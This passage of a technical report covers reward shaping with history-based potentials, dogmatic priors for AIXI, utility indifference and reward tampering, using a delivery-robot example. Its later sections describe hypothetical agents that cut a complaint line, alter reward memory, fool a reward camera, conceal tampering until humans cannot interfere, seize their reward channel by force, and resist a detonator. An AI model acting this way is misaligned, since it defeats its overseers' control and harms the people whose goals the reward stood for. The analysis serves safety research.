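Potential-based shaping can remove this side effect if the potential depends on the history. Kim and colleagues proposed this in 2015 for one particular Bayesian algorithm, though according to Lidayan and colleagues they did not prove that the classical theorem still holds. The pseudo-reward has the familiar form:

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

Here φ can be any measure of how good the agent's situation is, including how much it knows. A simple example is the number of different states visited so far. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) uses potentials over beliefs in the same way, for an agent searching for the source of a smell.

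Lidayan and colleagues' main theorem is that a pseudo-reward keeps a Bayes-optimal algorithm Bayes-optimal in every BAMDP if and only if it has this form. The "if" direction follows from the same cancellation as in the classical proof, with learning algorithms in place of policies.

The proof is harder than in the classical case because the history includes rewards, and the agent learns from them. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 6 for its first trip down the third route and can't tell the bonus from its ordinary reward. It then receives 21 or 11, and its prior assigns zero probability to both. Lidayan and colleagues avoid this by leaving the pseudo-reward out of the history. The agent knows from the start how the pseudo-reward is determined, so receiving it is not evidence about the world.

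The cancellation also requires φ to be bounded, which their definition leaves out. Without a bound, every pseudo-reward has the required form, because each history has exactly one predecessor and a designer can work out φ one step at a time. For example, the flat penalty of 3 a day on the short route has this form, yet it changes the robot's choice. If the potential starts at zero, it must be −3.33 after one day on that route, −7.04 after two and about −678 after thirty. The leftover term γᵀφ(h_T) then approaches −30, the discounted total of the penalty, instead of zero.

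For the converse, Lidayan and colleagues look for a step where the pseudo-reward is larger, by some amount Δ, than a potential would have given. They build a world where that step earns Δ/2 less real reward than the alternative. Shaping then makes the step better than the alternative by Δ/2.

Rewards cause a problem here too, because changing the alternative's reward also changes the history. The published proof calculates the alternative's pseudo-reward as though its first reward had been zero, which matters if the pseudo-reward depends on past rewards. For example, a bonus equal to the reward just received doubles every return, so it never changes the best behaviour, but no bounded potential can produce it. The classical theorem makes a separate exception for multiplying rewards by a positive constant, and the version for histories needs one too.

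The first half also holds approximately for agents that plan only k steps ahead. Lidayan and colleagues bound the expected return such an agent can lose, compared with a Bayes-optimal one, by

2γᵏ(φ_max + R_max · γ / (1 − γ))

where φ_max and R_max are the largest sizes of the potential and the reward. With γ = 0.9, rewards up to 10 and potentials up to 30, an agent planning 30 days ahead can lose about 10, and one planning 60 days ahead about 0.4.

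Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem in meta-reinforcement learning, where one algorithm, the meta-learner, trains another to learn well across many tasks. Each task was a pair of slot-machine arms, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, in random order. The trained agent had ten pulls. At first it switched arms too often, so the researchers shaped the meta-learner's reward using the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm paid out first.

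The meta-learner found good strategies sooner when this count was used as a potential, and it still converged to the optimal one. Using the same count as a plain bonus produced an agent that stuck too rigidly with the first arm that paid out and never became optimal. If the first pull pays out, the arm has a one-in-ten chance of being the worse one, and the plain bonus then rewards the agent for staying with it whatever happens next. The results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

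### Potentials that never go down

Most reinforcement learning algorithms look for a policy that does well in each episode, rather than meta-learning. A potential over the history doesn't reset when an episode ends, so the term left over at the end can depend on the policy. For instance, if the potential were the latest prediction error, an agent could raise it by finishing the episode in front of the noisy television.

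Lidayan and colleagues' second theorem addresses this by requiring a potential that is bounded and never decreases during training. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, after which it can give the agent's chosen policy only a tiny advantage over any other. So for any margin ε, there is a point in training after which a policy that maximises the shaped return is within ε of the best real return. Bahrpeyma considers this guarantee weaker than the first theorem's because it is approximate and holds only eventually. The theorem doesn't specify how long that takes.

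The number of different things an agent has tried can serve as such a potential. The true value of information does not always qualify, because under Lidayan and colleagues' definition it falls when the caterpillar finds the bush empty.

In one experiment, an agent faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, worth 10 per pull. The environment had a single state, so a classical potential would have added the same amount to every pull. The experiment instead used the number of different levers tried so far as the potential. Over 32 runs, agents with this potential tried more levers than agents without it, and still settled on the right one. Other agents received a plain bonus for variety, equal to ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls, which measures how evenly the pulls were spread across levers. With natural logarithms, pulling ten different levers in a row earns a bonus of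 about 23 per step, more than the correct lever's reward of 10. Agents with this bonus kept switching between the correct lever and others.

Mountain Car is a standard test in which a car in a valley must reach a flag on a hill. It can only get there by first driving up the opposite slope to build momentum. Each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs of each:

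- A plain reward for the current distance got the car further up the slopes early on, but then taught it to avoid the flag, because reaching the flag ended the episode and the reward with it. The researchers multiplied distance by 4, so anywhere more than 0.25 from the bottom the bonus outweighed the cost of a step.
- The current distance as a classical potential did no harm but didn't help the car learn either. They suggest that this is because the car loses the reward again as soon as it rolls back.
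- The greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time and used as a potential over the history, got the car to the flag sooner and did not teach it to avoid the flag.

They also repaired Curiosity for the eight-state television problem by replacing the original bonus with a fixed measure of how unfamiliar each state is, used as a classical potential, plus the best accuracy the agent's model had reached on a fixed set of transitions. Over 20 runs, the agent found the real reward faster than with no bonus and didn't get stuck at the television. All of these tests are small, and a designer still has to come up with a suitable potential.

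### When the potential itself changes

A potential over the history is a fixed rule whose input keeps changing. Bahrpeyma, whose 2026 review compares many kinds of shaping, separates this from methods that revise the rule itself during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for example, keeps improving its potential as the agent trains. It relies on a 2012 result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko, who showed that the cancellation survives if each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves one state and the potential in force when it arrives at the next:

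F = γφ_{k+1}(s′) − φ_k(s)

Bahrpeyma's main addition is to state what this result assumes. If the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates, the guarantee applies to the learner and its environment taken together, and doesn't necessarily hold for the original task.

Many systems also store past steps and train on them again later, which can break the cancellation. Suppose the agent moved from a state with potential 5 to one with potential 10, which gave a pseudo-reward of 4 at γ = 0.9. If the system later raises the second potential to 20 but updates only that potential in the stored step, the pseudo-reward becomes 13. The next stored step still subtracts 10, so 9 units of reward are never cancelled. Updating both potentials in every stored step avoids the mismatch, but the shaped reward then changes slightly each time the potential changes.

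How an episode ends also matters. Lidayan and colleagues say that Devlin and Kudenko's proof doesn't cover tasks divided into episodes. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts novelty bonuses into potential-based form. Lidayan and colleagues say it does this by cancelling all earlier pseudo-rewards on an episode's last step, and they object that this treats what the agent has learned as worthless once the episode ends.

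Like the classical theorem, these guarantees don't cover how fast the agent learns. Bahrpeyma cites deep-learning experiments in which adding a constant to every potential measurably changed how well shaping worked, although in the idealised theory it has no effect.

### Faithful to which reward?

Lidayan and colleagues describe potentials over the history as "immune to reward-hacking" in meta-learning. They use "reward-hacking" to mean settling on behaviour that earns more shaped reward at the expense of the original reward. The guarantee takes the original reward and the prior as given, and doesn't ensure that either is what the designer would want.

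Suppose the delivery robot's designer tries to get it off the short route with a potential of −30 from the residents' first complaint onwards. The robot loses 27 on the day of the complaint. Every day after that, it gains 0.9 × (−30) + 30 = 3, and those gains, discounted to the day of the complaint, total exactly 27 and cancel the loss. A Bayes-optimal robot takes this into account and stays on the short route. By the theorem, no bounded potential would change that choice, however much information about the residents it includes.

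Potential-based shaping can't make up for a mistaken prior either. If the designer knows that the third route is good but the robot's prior gives that only a 5% chance, no bounded potential will get a Bayes-optimal robot to try it. The pseudo-rewards might influence a simpler learner, which doesn't work out in advance that they will cancel. To change what the Bayes-optimal robot does, the designer has to change its prior or the reward it is trying to earn.

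## Can a prior alone fix what the agent does?

Reward shaping with bounded potentials can't stop a Bayes-optimal robot from taking the short route, but changing its prior might. Suppose the designer leaves the rewards as they are and builds the robot to expect a fine on that route. The robot still maximizes expected reward, and it now has a reason to take the long route.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable prior can make AIXI behave in almost any way. AIXI is an idealised agent that gives every computable environment some probability. They meant the result as a criticism of AIXI, but a designer could also read it as a way to control such an agent through its prior.

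### A prior that makes every action equally good

Leike and Hutter's first construction is for an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps. They base the universal prior on an unusual programming language, in which the first m bits of every program serve as a key, one bit for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the computer swaps the agent's action at that step for the other one, and if the bit is 0 it leaves the action alone. It then passes the resulting actions to an ordinary program for an environment.

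Under the universal prior, program bits are random coin flips, so each key bit is 1 with probability one half. Whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive either action. Experience doesn't help, because the computer uses each key bit only once, and knowing one key bit gives no information about the next. Every policy therefore has the same expected return, so all policies are optimal. Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior.

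An agent with this prior does whatever its tie-breaking rule selects. A designer could write good behaviour into that rule, but then the rule determines the behaviour, and the prior only stops the rewards from changing it. The construction is also artificial, since every program in the language is more than m bits long, and the theorem no longer holds if the agent lives longer than m steps.

### The dogmatic prior

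The second construction singles out one policy. Leike and Hutter scale rewards and values to lie between 0 and 1, so that a value of 1 means full reward forever and 0 means none. Take any policy π that a program can compute, any universal mixture ξ, and any number ε above zero. The theorem is that there is another universal mixture, ξ′, with this property:

after every history h that is consistent with π and has V(π, ξ, h) > ε, the action π(h) is the only optimal one under ξ′.

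Here V(π, ξ, h) is the value that the ordinary mixture ξ assigns to continuing to follow π after h. So the agent follows π as long as this value is greater than ε. The proof has four steps.

1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. At the first action that π would not take, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell". A program can check the agent's actions against π, so ν belongs to the class of environments that AIXI considers.
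2. Mix the two: ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every environment in the class still has some weight, so ξ′ is universal. The weights sum to less than one, which the definition allows. As shares of the total they are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ, so with ε = 0.01 the first has 99%.
3. Update on experience. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, and the shares never change.
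4. Compare the actions. Disobeying earns 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Obeying is worth V(π, ξ, h) in both, which is more than ε by assumption. The agent obeys.

The belief lasts because nothing the agent sees while obeying is more likely if hell doesn't exist than if it does. This is true even though the agent updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires. It could learn that the belief is false only by disobeying, and the threat of hell deters it from doing so.

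A dogmatic prior can make an agent do very badly. For example, a task might give a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit of a sequence and 0 for each wrong one. A policy that gets every third bit right has an average reward of 1/3, well above a small ε. An agent with a dogmatic prior for that policy gets a third of the bits right forever, fewer than it would get by tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter point out that a dogmatic prior can likewise keep an agent on one slot-machine arm, or in one loop of states, as long as the arm or loop gives some reward.

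In the prediction task, an agent that looks only one step ahead can learn the sequence and then disobey the policy when it knows the policy's next guess will be wrong. That guess would earn nothing, so the agent loses no reward by disobeying, and "no threat of hell can deter it". An agent that looks further ahead also knows the guess is wrong, but makes it anyway to protect later rewards.

A designer can easily satisfy the condition on ε for a long time, because there are only finitely many histories of a given length. Discounting makes rewards in the distant future almost negligible, so a small enough ε covers every history that matters. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's return in any environment then comes as close to π's as the designer likes. If the agent has a finite lifetime, π does not need to be computable.

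The theory of AIXI has no neutral standard for rejecting such a prior. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected return over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. But the score depends on which universal prior is used. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one prior can score almost the minimum under another, and that doing nothing scores almost the maximum under some universal priors.

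### When the robot tests the belief

Suppose the designer gives the delivery robot a prior probability p that the short route carries a fine of 20 per trip. In fact there is no fine. One trip is enough for the robot to learn this, because the day's reward is −10 with the fine and 10 without it.

If the robot never tries the short route, it takes the long one every day, which is worth 80. If it tries the short route and pays a fine, it gets −10 on the first day and then goes back to the long route, which comes to −10 + 0.9 × 80 = 62. If there is no fine, it stays on the short route and gets 100. Trying is therefore worth

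p × 62 + (1 − p) × 100 = 100 − 38p

and the robot tries when p is below 20/38, or about 0.53.

At p = 0.5, trying the short route is worth 81. The robot takes it on the first morning, pays no fine, and drops the belief. From then on it behaves as if the designer had never given it the belief. At p = 0.55, trying the short route is worth 79.1, so the robot takes the long route. The long route earns 8 whether or not the short route carries a fine, so p stays at 0.55 and the robot takes the long route every morning, forever.

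If the robot tries the route, it gains G when the threat is empty and loses L when the threat is real. It therefore tries the route when p, its probability that the threat is real, is below G / (G + L). With the fine of 20, G is 20, because the robot earns 2 more a day from then on, and L is 18, because it gets −10 once instead of 8.

| Threat | Discount factor | G | L | Robot tries the route if p is below |
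|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 20 per trip | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 0.53 |
| Fine of 20 per trip | 0.99 | 200 | 18 | 0.92 |
| Fine of 200 per trip | 0.9 | 20 | 198 | 0.09 |
| No reward ever again | 0.9 | 20 | 80 | 0.20 |
| No reward ever again | 0.99 | 200 | 800 | 0.20 |

A more patient robot is harder to deter with a fine. It pays the fine at most once before turning back, while the possible gain lasts as long as the robot values future rewards. As the discount factor approaches 1, the threshold also approaches 1, so only near certainty of a fine keeps the robot off the route. Patience makes no difference when the punishment is permanent, because the possible loss then grows in step with the possible gain, which is why hell in the dogmatic prior lasts forever.

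Leike and Hutter mention an exception that fits this pattern. Ergodic MDPs are roughly those where the agent can always get back to where it was, so no hypothesis in the class of all ergodic MDPs includes a permanent hell. In that class, a Bayes-optimal agent ends up acting optimally if its effective horizon grows without limit.

The robot's belief lasted because a day on the long route gave it no information about fines, and a designer has to be careful to keep it that way. Suppose the robot starts at p = 0.9 but also believes that, if there are fines, it will see an inspector from the depot on one day in ten. Each day without an inspector multiplies the odds of a fine by 0.9. Since watching takes no extra effort, the robot waits until p falls below the earlier threshold, reaching about 0.37 after 26 days without a sighting. It then takes the short route and finds no fine. A more detailed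 false belief gives the robot more ways to find out that it is false without disobeying.

### What experience corrects and what it leaves alone

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that Bayesian learners come to predict correctly under weak conditions. In Leike's statement of the theorem, P is the true distribution of the observations and Q is the learner's. If every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, then with probability one, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any future event shrinks to zero.

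A prior meets this condition if it contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true distribution positive weight. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) stress in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that convergence then doesn't require the future to resemble the past. The theorem also covers general claims. If all ravens are black, a learner that keeps observing ravens will eventually give a probability close to 1 to the claim that all ravens are black, even though it has seen only some of them.

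Leike gives a limit on how many wrong guesses a bad prior can cause when the learner predicts a fixed sequence of symbols. When the learner guesses wrong, it has given the correct symbol a probability of at most one half, so seeing that symbol at least doubles the weight of the true hypothesis. That weight can't exceed 1, so if it starts at one in a million, the learner makes fewer than 20 wrong guesses in total.

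These results concern only what the learner observes. A dogmatic agent predicts everything that happens to it as well as an agent with the ordinary prior does, and is wrong only about what would happen if it disobeyed. Beliefs that no observation bears on, such as some beliefs about what the designer values, can persist without a threat that deters the agent from testing them. A later section covers these beliefs.

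The agent has no reason to expect its belief to turn out false. Leike shows that posterior weights form a martingale, so the average of the posteriors an agent thinks it may reach equals its present belief. At p = 0.5, the robot thinks its first trip is equally likely to move p to 1 or to 0. The designer knows that there is no fine and that p will go to 0. A designer who relies on the agent's false belief should therefore expect any decisive test to correct it.

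### Exploration as the test of a prior

Anything that makes an agent try actions it considers worse will eventually test such a belief. The designer, for example, could steer the robot down the short route once. Some learning algorithms, such as Thompson sampling, explore without help.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version of Thompson sampling for agents like AIXI. The agent samples an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then samples again. The paper proves that, for any true environment in the class, the expected gap between this policy's value and the best attainable value goes to zero, which is not guaranteed for a Bayes-optimal agent.

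A Bayes-optimal robot with p = 0.9 never tries the short route. With Thompson sampling, the robot has a one-in-ten chance at each draw of picking the world without fines, and it takes the short route as soon as it does. If it draws every 29 days, its effective horizon from earlier in the report, it first spends an average of nine draws, or about 260 days, on the long route. With p = 0.999, the average wait is about 79 years. Only p = 1 keeps this robot on the long route forever. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and this example shows how slow convergence can be.

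However, an agent that explores will test true warnings as well as false ones. If the short route crossed a bridge that would collapse under the robot, a robot using Thompson sampling would cross it sooner or later. Leike and colleagues also bound the total reward the agent loses by not knowing the environment in advance, but to do so they must assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

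Leike and Hutter raise the same worry about BayesExp, an algorithm by Tor Lattimore that adds bursts of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet BayesExp's standard of optimality by walking into a trap, since acting as well as possible inside a trap is easy.

An agent that explores enough to correct a bad prior will also lose a false belief that its designer finds useful. To keep that belief in place, the designer has to prevent the exploration, which also stops the agent from correcting its other mistakes about the same actions.

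### False beliefs in place of preferences

An agent that maximises expected reward multiplies the probability of each possible world by the reward it would get there and adds up the results, so its choices depend only on these products. A robot that gives a world with fines a probability of 0.9 and a world without them 0.1 therefore acts exactly like one that gives each world 0.5 but counts rewards in the world with fines nine times as heavily. The two robots still act alike after seeing the same evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies both sets of products by the same likelihoods.

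Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, uses this kind of equivalence as a safety measure. In his scenario, people don't know an AI's exact goals, so someone holds a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against them. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposes correcting the AI's utility function so that it is indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

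Let X be the event that decides this, with X = 1 if the explosives work and X = 0 if they fail. Take all the possible worlds with the same history up to X, and let U₁ and U₀ be their average utilities when X = 1 and when X = 0. The corrected utility v is the same as the original u when X = 0, and when X = 1 it is

v = u − U₁ + U₀

If the AI's future is worth 100 to it on average when the explosives fail and 0 when they work, the correction adds 100 to every world in which they work, so the average is 100 either way. Armstrong proves that, up to the moment of X, the AI makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X. It acts as if the explosives were certain to fail, although it knows how likely they are to work.

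Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief" and state the equivalence as a theorem. Let Z be an event whose probability the agent can't influence, which they call unriggable. An agent that maximises R and acts as if Z were impossible behaves in the same way as an agent with accurate beliefs that maximises

R′ = c if Z happens, and R if it doesn't

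where c is any constant. For example, suppose someone offers the agent a bet on a fair coin that wins 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads. An agent certain of tails accepts. So does an agent that knows the coin is fair but gets the same reward c whatever it does if the coin lands heads, because the bet can then make a difference to it only on tails.

The proof starts from the second agent's expected reward, which is c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × (the expected R given that Z doesn't happen). The agent can't influence P(Z), so its policy can change only the expected R given that Z doesn't happen, which is what the first agent maximises. If the agent could influence P(Z), the argument would fail, because the agent might try to bring Z about or prevent it.

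The running example is a robot at a concert venue that is supposed to give wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. A human checks its judgment of a visitor's age 1% of the time, and the robot loses 1 if it was wrong. It earns 1 for each drink it sells. Half the visitors are under age, and judging age by looks is right two times in three. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for going by looks.

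Armstrong and O'Rourke then set the robot's reward to zero whenever no human checks. The robot still assigns a low probability to checks, but it acts as if they always happened, because its reward depends on its actions only when a human checks. If the visitor looks adult, giving a wristband now earns an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and withholding it earns nothing, so the robot gives one. If the visitor looks under age, giving a wristband earns an average of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the robot withholds it.

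Changing the reward has an advantage over changing the prior, because it doesn't give the robot a false belief that evidence could correct. A robot that believed in constant checks would soon notice visitors going past unchecked and lose the belief.

The same difference appears with the delivery robot. A belief of p = 0.15 in the fine of 20 lowers the expected reward of the short route by 3, just as the flat penalty of 3 does. A robot that ignored what it might learn would take the long route in both cases. But a Bayes-optimal robot with the belief tries the short route, finds no fine and keeps using that route, whereas the flat penalty remains however many trips the robot makes.

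Armstrong warns that indifference's correction may fail if the AI becomes certain before X that X = 0 can't happen, because calculating U₀ then means dividing zero by zero. He therefore recommends tying X to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. Effective disbelief has a similar problem, because the wristband robot would have no reason to prefer any action over another if it found out for certain that no human would check a visitor.

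### What the method asks of the designer

To build the dogmatic prior, the designer needs a program for the policy π. Leike and Hutter calculate that defining the new prior in terms of the old one takes roughly as many bits as describing π and ε. But a designer who already had a program for the good policy could run it instead of building a learning agent.

The proof also works for a rule that only forbids certain actions, because the environment ν only has to distinguish obedience from disobedience. Suppose ν behaves like ξ until the agent first breaks the rule, and then sends the agent to hell. By the same four steps, the agent keeps the rule as long as some way of keeping it has expected reward above ε, and it pursues reward as usual within the rule.

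The delivery robot's designer would then only need to write "stay out of the short street". But the robot would still judge every other street only by its reward. If a second residential street gave a reward of 9 a day, the robot would use that street and disturb the people there instead.

The robot obeys because it expects to lose reward if it doesn't, so its obedience depends on how much it has to lose. Take a robot with p = 0.6, which normally stays on the long route. If roadworks cut the long route's reward from 8 to 6, the robot gains more by switching if the threat is empty and loses less if it is real, so the threshold for staying rises from 0.53 to 0.71. The robot tries the short route and isn't fined. When the roadworks end, it doesn't go back, because it no longer expects a fine.

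Fear of the fine also gives the robot a reason to investigate whether it is real. With p = 0.6, the robot's expected return is 80. If it could find out without giving up any return, this would rise to 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 100 = 88, so it would give up as much as 8 to learn something the designer needs it not to know. A dogmatic prior for a complete policy prevents this investigation too, because under that prior any enquiry the policy doesn't include also leads to hell.

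The belief also has nothing to do with the residents. If they all moved away, the designer would be happy for the robot to use the short route, but the robot would still avoid it.

### Bad hypotheses that nobody chose

An agent can also have such beliefs without anyone intending it. A universal prior already includes, for every computable policy, a hypothesis that disobeying that policy leads to hell. It also includes countless other hypotheses that fit everything the agent has seen but predict something extreme for an action the agent hasn't tried. Researchers call a hypothesis malign if it would lead the agent to behave badly.

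An ordinary programming language would probably give each of these hypotheses little weight, but there is no agreed test for what counts as ordinary. Modifying a language to produce a dogmatic prior with ε = 1/1000 makes the programs for all the usual environments only about 10 bits longer. One could require that a language be easy to translate into a standard one and back, but Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. They also report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find a natural choice of programming language by comparing how easily languages simulate one another, and showed that the method gives no answer. A designer can instead penalise a whole kind of hypothesis, such as those that need a lot of memory, as a proposal in the next section does.

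Some of the most worrying malign hypotheses are about the reward itself. In a reply to a comment on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth (2026) points out that AIXI treats the source of its rewards as part of the environment, so it has to learn how its rewards arise. If a bad hypothesis about this has too much prior weight, AIXI may believe it indefinitely, because the belief discourages the exploration that would correct it.

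For example, suppose the delivery robot's prior gives a high probability to the hypothesis that all rewards will stop forever unless it visits the town fountain every day. The robot gives up little by going, so it goes, and each day's reward is what the hypothesis predicted. Someone watching would conclude that the robot wanted to visit the fountain.

Wyeth compares this to goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system learns a goal that agreed with its reward during training but differs from it elsewhere. AIXI's goal is still to maximise expected reward, but its behaviour may look much like that of such a system. Wyeth adds that the distinction between goals and beliefs may be fragile, and that nobody can be sure that trained neural networks are trying to maximise reward at all. The founders of AIXI Labs, a safety lab built around this theory, believe that reinforcement-learning agents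 with long horizons become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, but they concede in *Announcing AIXI Labs* that this claim needs to be made more rigorous.

Where the distinction holds, it affects how to fix the problem. If the robot visits the fountain because of a false belief, someone can end the habit by keeping it away for a day and giving it the usual reward. This won't work if the robot has come to value the visits for their own sake, because a missed visit then gives it no reason to stop.

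## Why do accurate beliefs not make a reward maximiser share the designer's values?

A designer who keeps the delivery robot off the short route by making it believe in fines has to hope it never learns the truth. The designer could instead leave the robot's beliefs accurate and subtract 3 from its reward for every complaint that reaches the depot. If each day on the short route produces one complaint, this has the same effect as the flat penalty of 3, and the robot takes the long route.

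But the complaints come in on a telephone line, and the robot could spend a day cutting it. It would earn nothing that day and 10 a day on the short route from then on, which comes to 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90, compared with 80 for the long route. So the robot cuts the line, and this plan doesn't rest on any mistake. The robot may know that the residents are still unhappy, but it also knows that their unhappiness will no longer lower its reward, which is all it was built to maximise.

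This is reward tampering, also called wireheading, in which the agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that delivers it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) that AIXI would do this on a much larger scale. AIXI's prior includes the hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If there were then some way for AIXI to seize control of the key, by force if necessary, AIXI would find and use it.

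The malign hypotheses in the previous section were false, so the right experience could have corrected them. More experience doesn't make a reward maximiser share the designer's values, because it makes the agent better at finding out where its reward comes from.

### Three ways for a reward to go wrong

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, sort the sources of misalignment by where the reward comes from: a function programmed in advance, a human who issues rewards, or a function that the agent learns through interaction. The problems they cover include misspecified reward functions, wireheading and "delusion boxes", which feed an agent false observations. For the delivery robot, three of the possible failures look like this:

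- **Misspecified reward.** The robot gets 10 for the short route, exactly as the designer wrote. The designer left out the residents.
- **Corrupted signal.** A clerk types in a fair score every evening, and the robot changes the number in the computer's memory.
- **Corrupted observation.** A program works out the score from the robot's own pictures of parcels on doorsteps, and the robot photographs a picture of a doorstep. The scoring program and the memory both work as they should, but the input is false.

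A better reward function would fix only the misspecified reward. In the other two cases, the designer may have the right function or the right clerk, but the robot still gains by interfering with how they determine the number it receives.

AIXI's model puts the agent outside its environment, so it cannot represent a robot that alters its own memory. Everitt and Hutter therefore let the agent's policy at the next step depend on the state of the world and on the agent's last action. An agent can plan as if its policy will never change, or it can take into account that its actions may change its policy.

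They define misalignment as the expected gap between two utilities, the designer's and the agent's:

misalignment = E | u_designer − u_agent |

Both utilities are first rescaled to have mean 0 and mean square 1. For example, if a day is equally likely to go well or badly, each utility is either +1 or −1. Misalignment is 0 if the designer and the agent agree about which days are good, and 2 if they always disagree. The expectation is taken over what happens when the agent follows its actual policy, so the same reward can be well aligned in a robot that can't reach the telephone line and badly aligned in one that can.

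### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a designer could not avoid the problem just by rewarding exactly the right thing. In an interview for Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always a correct measure of how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect this number.

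Two hypotheses fit everything that the agent has seen so far:

- The reward is the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is far from the agent's own computation.
- The reward is the number that the camera sees. He calls this the proximal model.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses give every past reward the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the relative odds of the hypotheses the same as in the prior.

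The agent can test the box hypothesis against the camera hypothesis by holding a piece of paper with another number on it in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. No similar test could refute the camera hypothesis in favour of the box, because the agent learns the result of any test through the camera. More generally, Cohen and colleagues argue that when the designer sends a large reward to indicate that something in the world is good, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was the good thing. They write that "no observation can refute that".

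The camera hypothesis correctly describes where the agent's reward comes from. The designer wanted the agent to care about the box, but that wish isn't a fact about how rewards arise, so learning everything about its rewards would not teach the agent to care about the box.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on the same trade-off as the robot's trip down an untried route. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a day under either hypothesis. Controlling what the camera sees earns 1 a day if the camera hypothesis is true, and the test costs one day's reward. If q is the probability of the camera hypothesis, the agent tests when

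γ(0.6 + 0.4q) > 0.6

q has to be above 17% with a discount factor of 0.9, above 1.5% with 0.99, and above 0.15% with 0.999. A patient agent will therefore run the test even if its designer gave it a strong prior in favour of the box.

After the test, the agent still has to keep its reward high. If it taped a 1 in front of the camera, people would notice and switch it off. Cohen argues that a capable agent would therefore avoid small, visible acts of tampering until it could prevent people from interfering at all. It would also keep seeking more energy and better defences, such as a defence against comets, if they raised the probability of full reward for the next million years even slightly, because that would raise its expected reward. It would then be competing with people, who need some of that energy to grow food.

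In an article for The Decoder, the same researchers conclude that humanity would probably not survive if a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind were deployed.

### Which assumptions can fail?

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including about where its reward comes from.
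2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. Its prior doesn't favour the box hypothesis overwhelmingly.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, taking control of the reward for good is probably possible.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

Critics mostly object to how Cohen uses the first. Alex Turner argued in his post "Reward is not the optimization target" that reward selects among possible agents during training, and that the resulting agent needn't want reward. It might understand exactly how its reward arises and still pursue something else.

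Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent must learn in its first few attempts what counts as success in each game. It must therefore treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that anything could become far better than people at obtaining reward without trying to obtain it.

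This reply doesn't establish Cohen's conclusion, because an agent could use the score to find out how a new game works and still have no interest in a score it got by cheating. But this objection doesn't apply to the agents discussed so far in this report, because a Bayesian agent maximises reward by definition. Whether trained neural networks also do so is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

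The third assumption clearly fails for some agents. A chess program could in principle consider the hypothesis that it is on Earth and that a computer there issues its reward, but "I get reward when I win" is far simpler. If the prior favours simple hypotheses, the program will never have reason to investigate the alternative, and it is hard to see how it could test it by making chess moves. This protection weakens when the task requires the agent to understand computers and cameras, because the agent then already has most of what it needs to represent the camera hypothesis, which adds little complexity.

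One of the interviewers suggested breaking the tie during training. The designer would hold paper in front of the camera a few times and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen points out that this message also has to reach the agent through some channel, such as a button. The agent can then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the original camera hypothesis but fits just as well. He thinks that adding more such complications might eventually give the box hypothesis a large enough advantage in the prior, and he would like people to study this.

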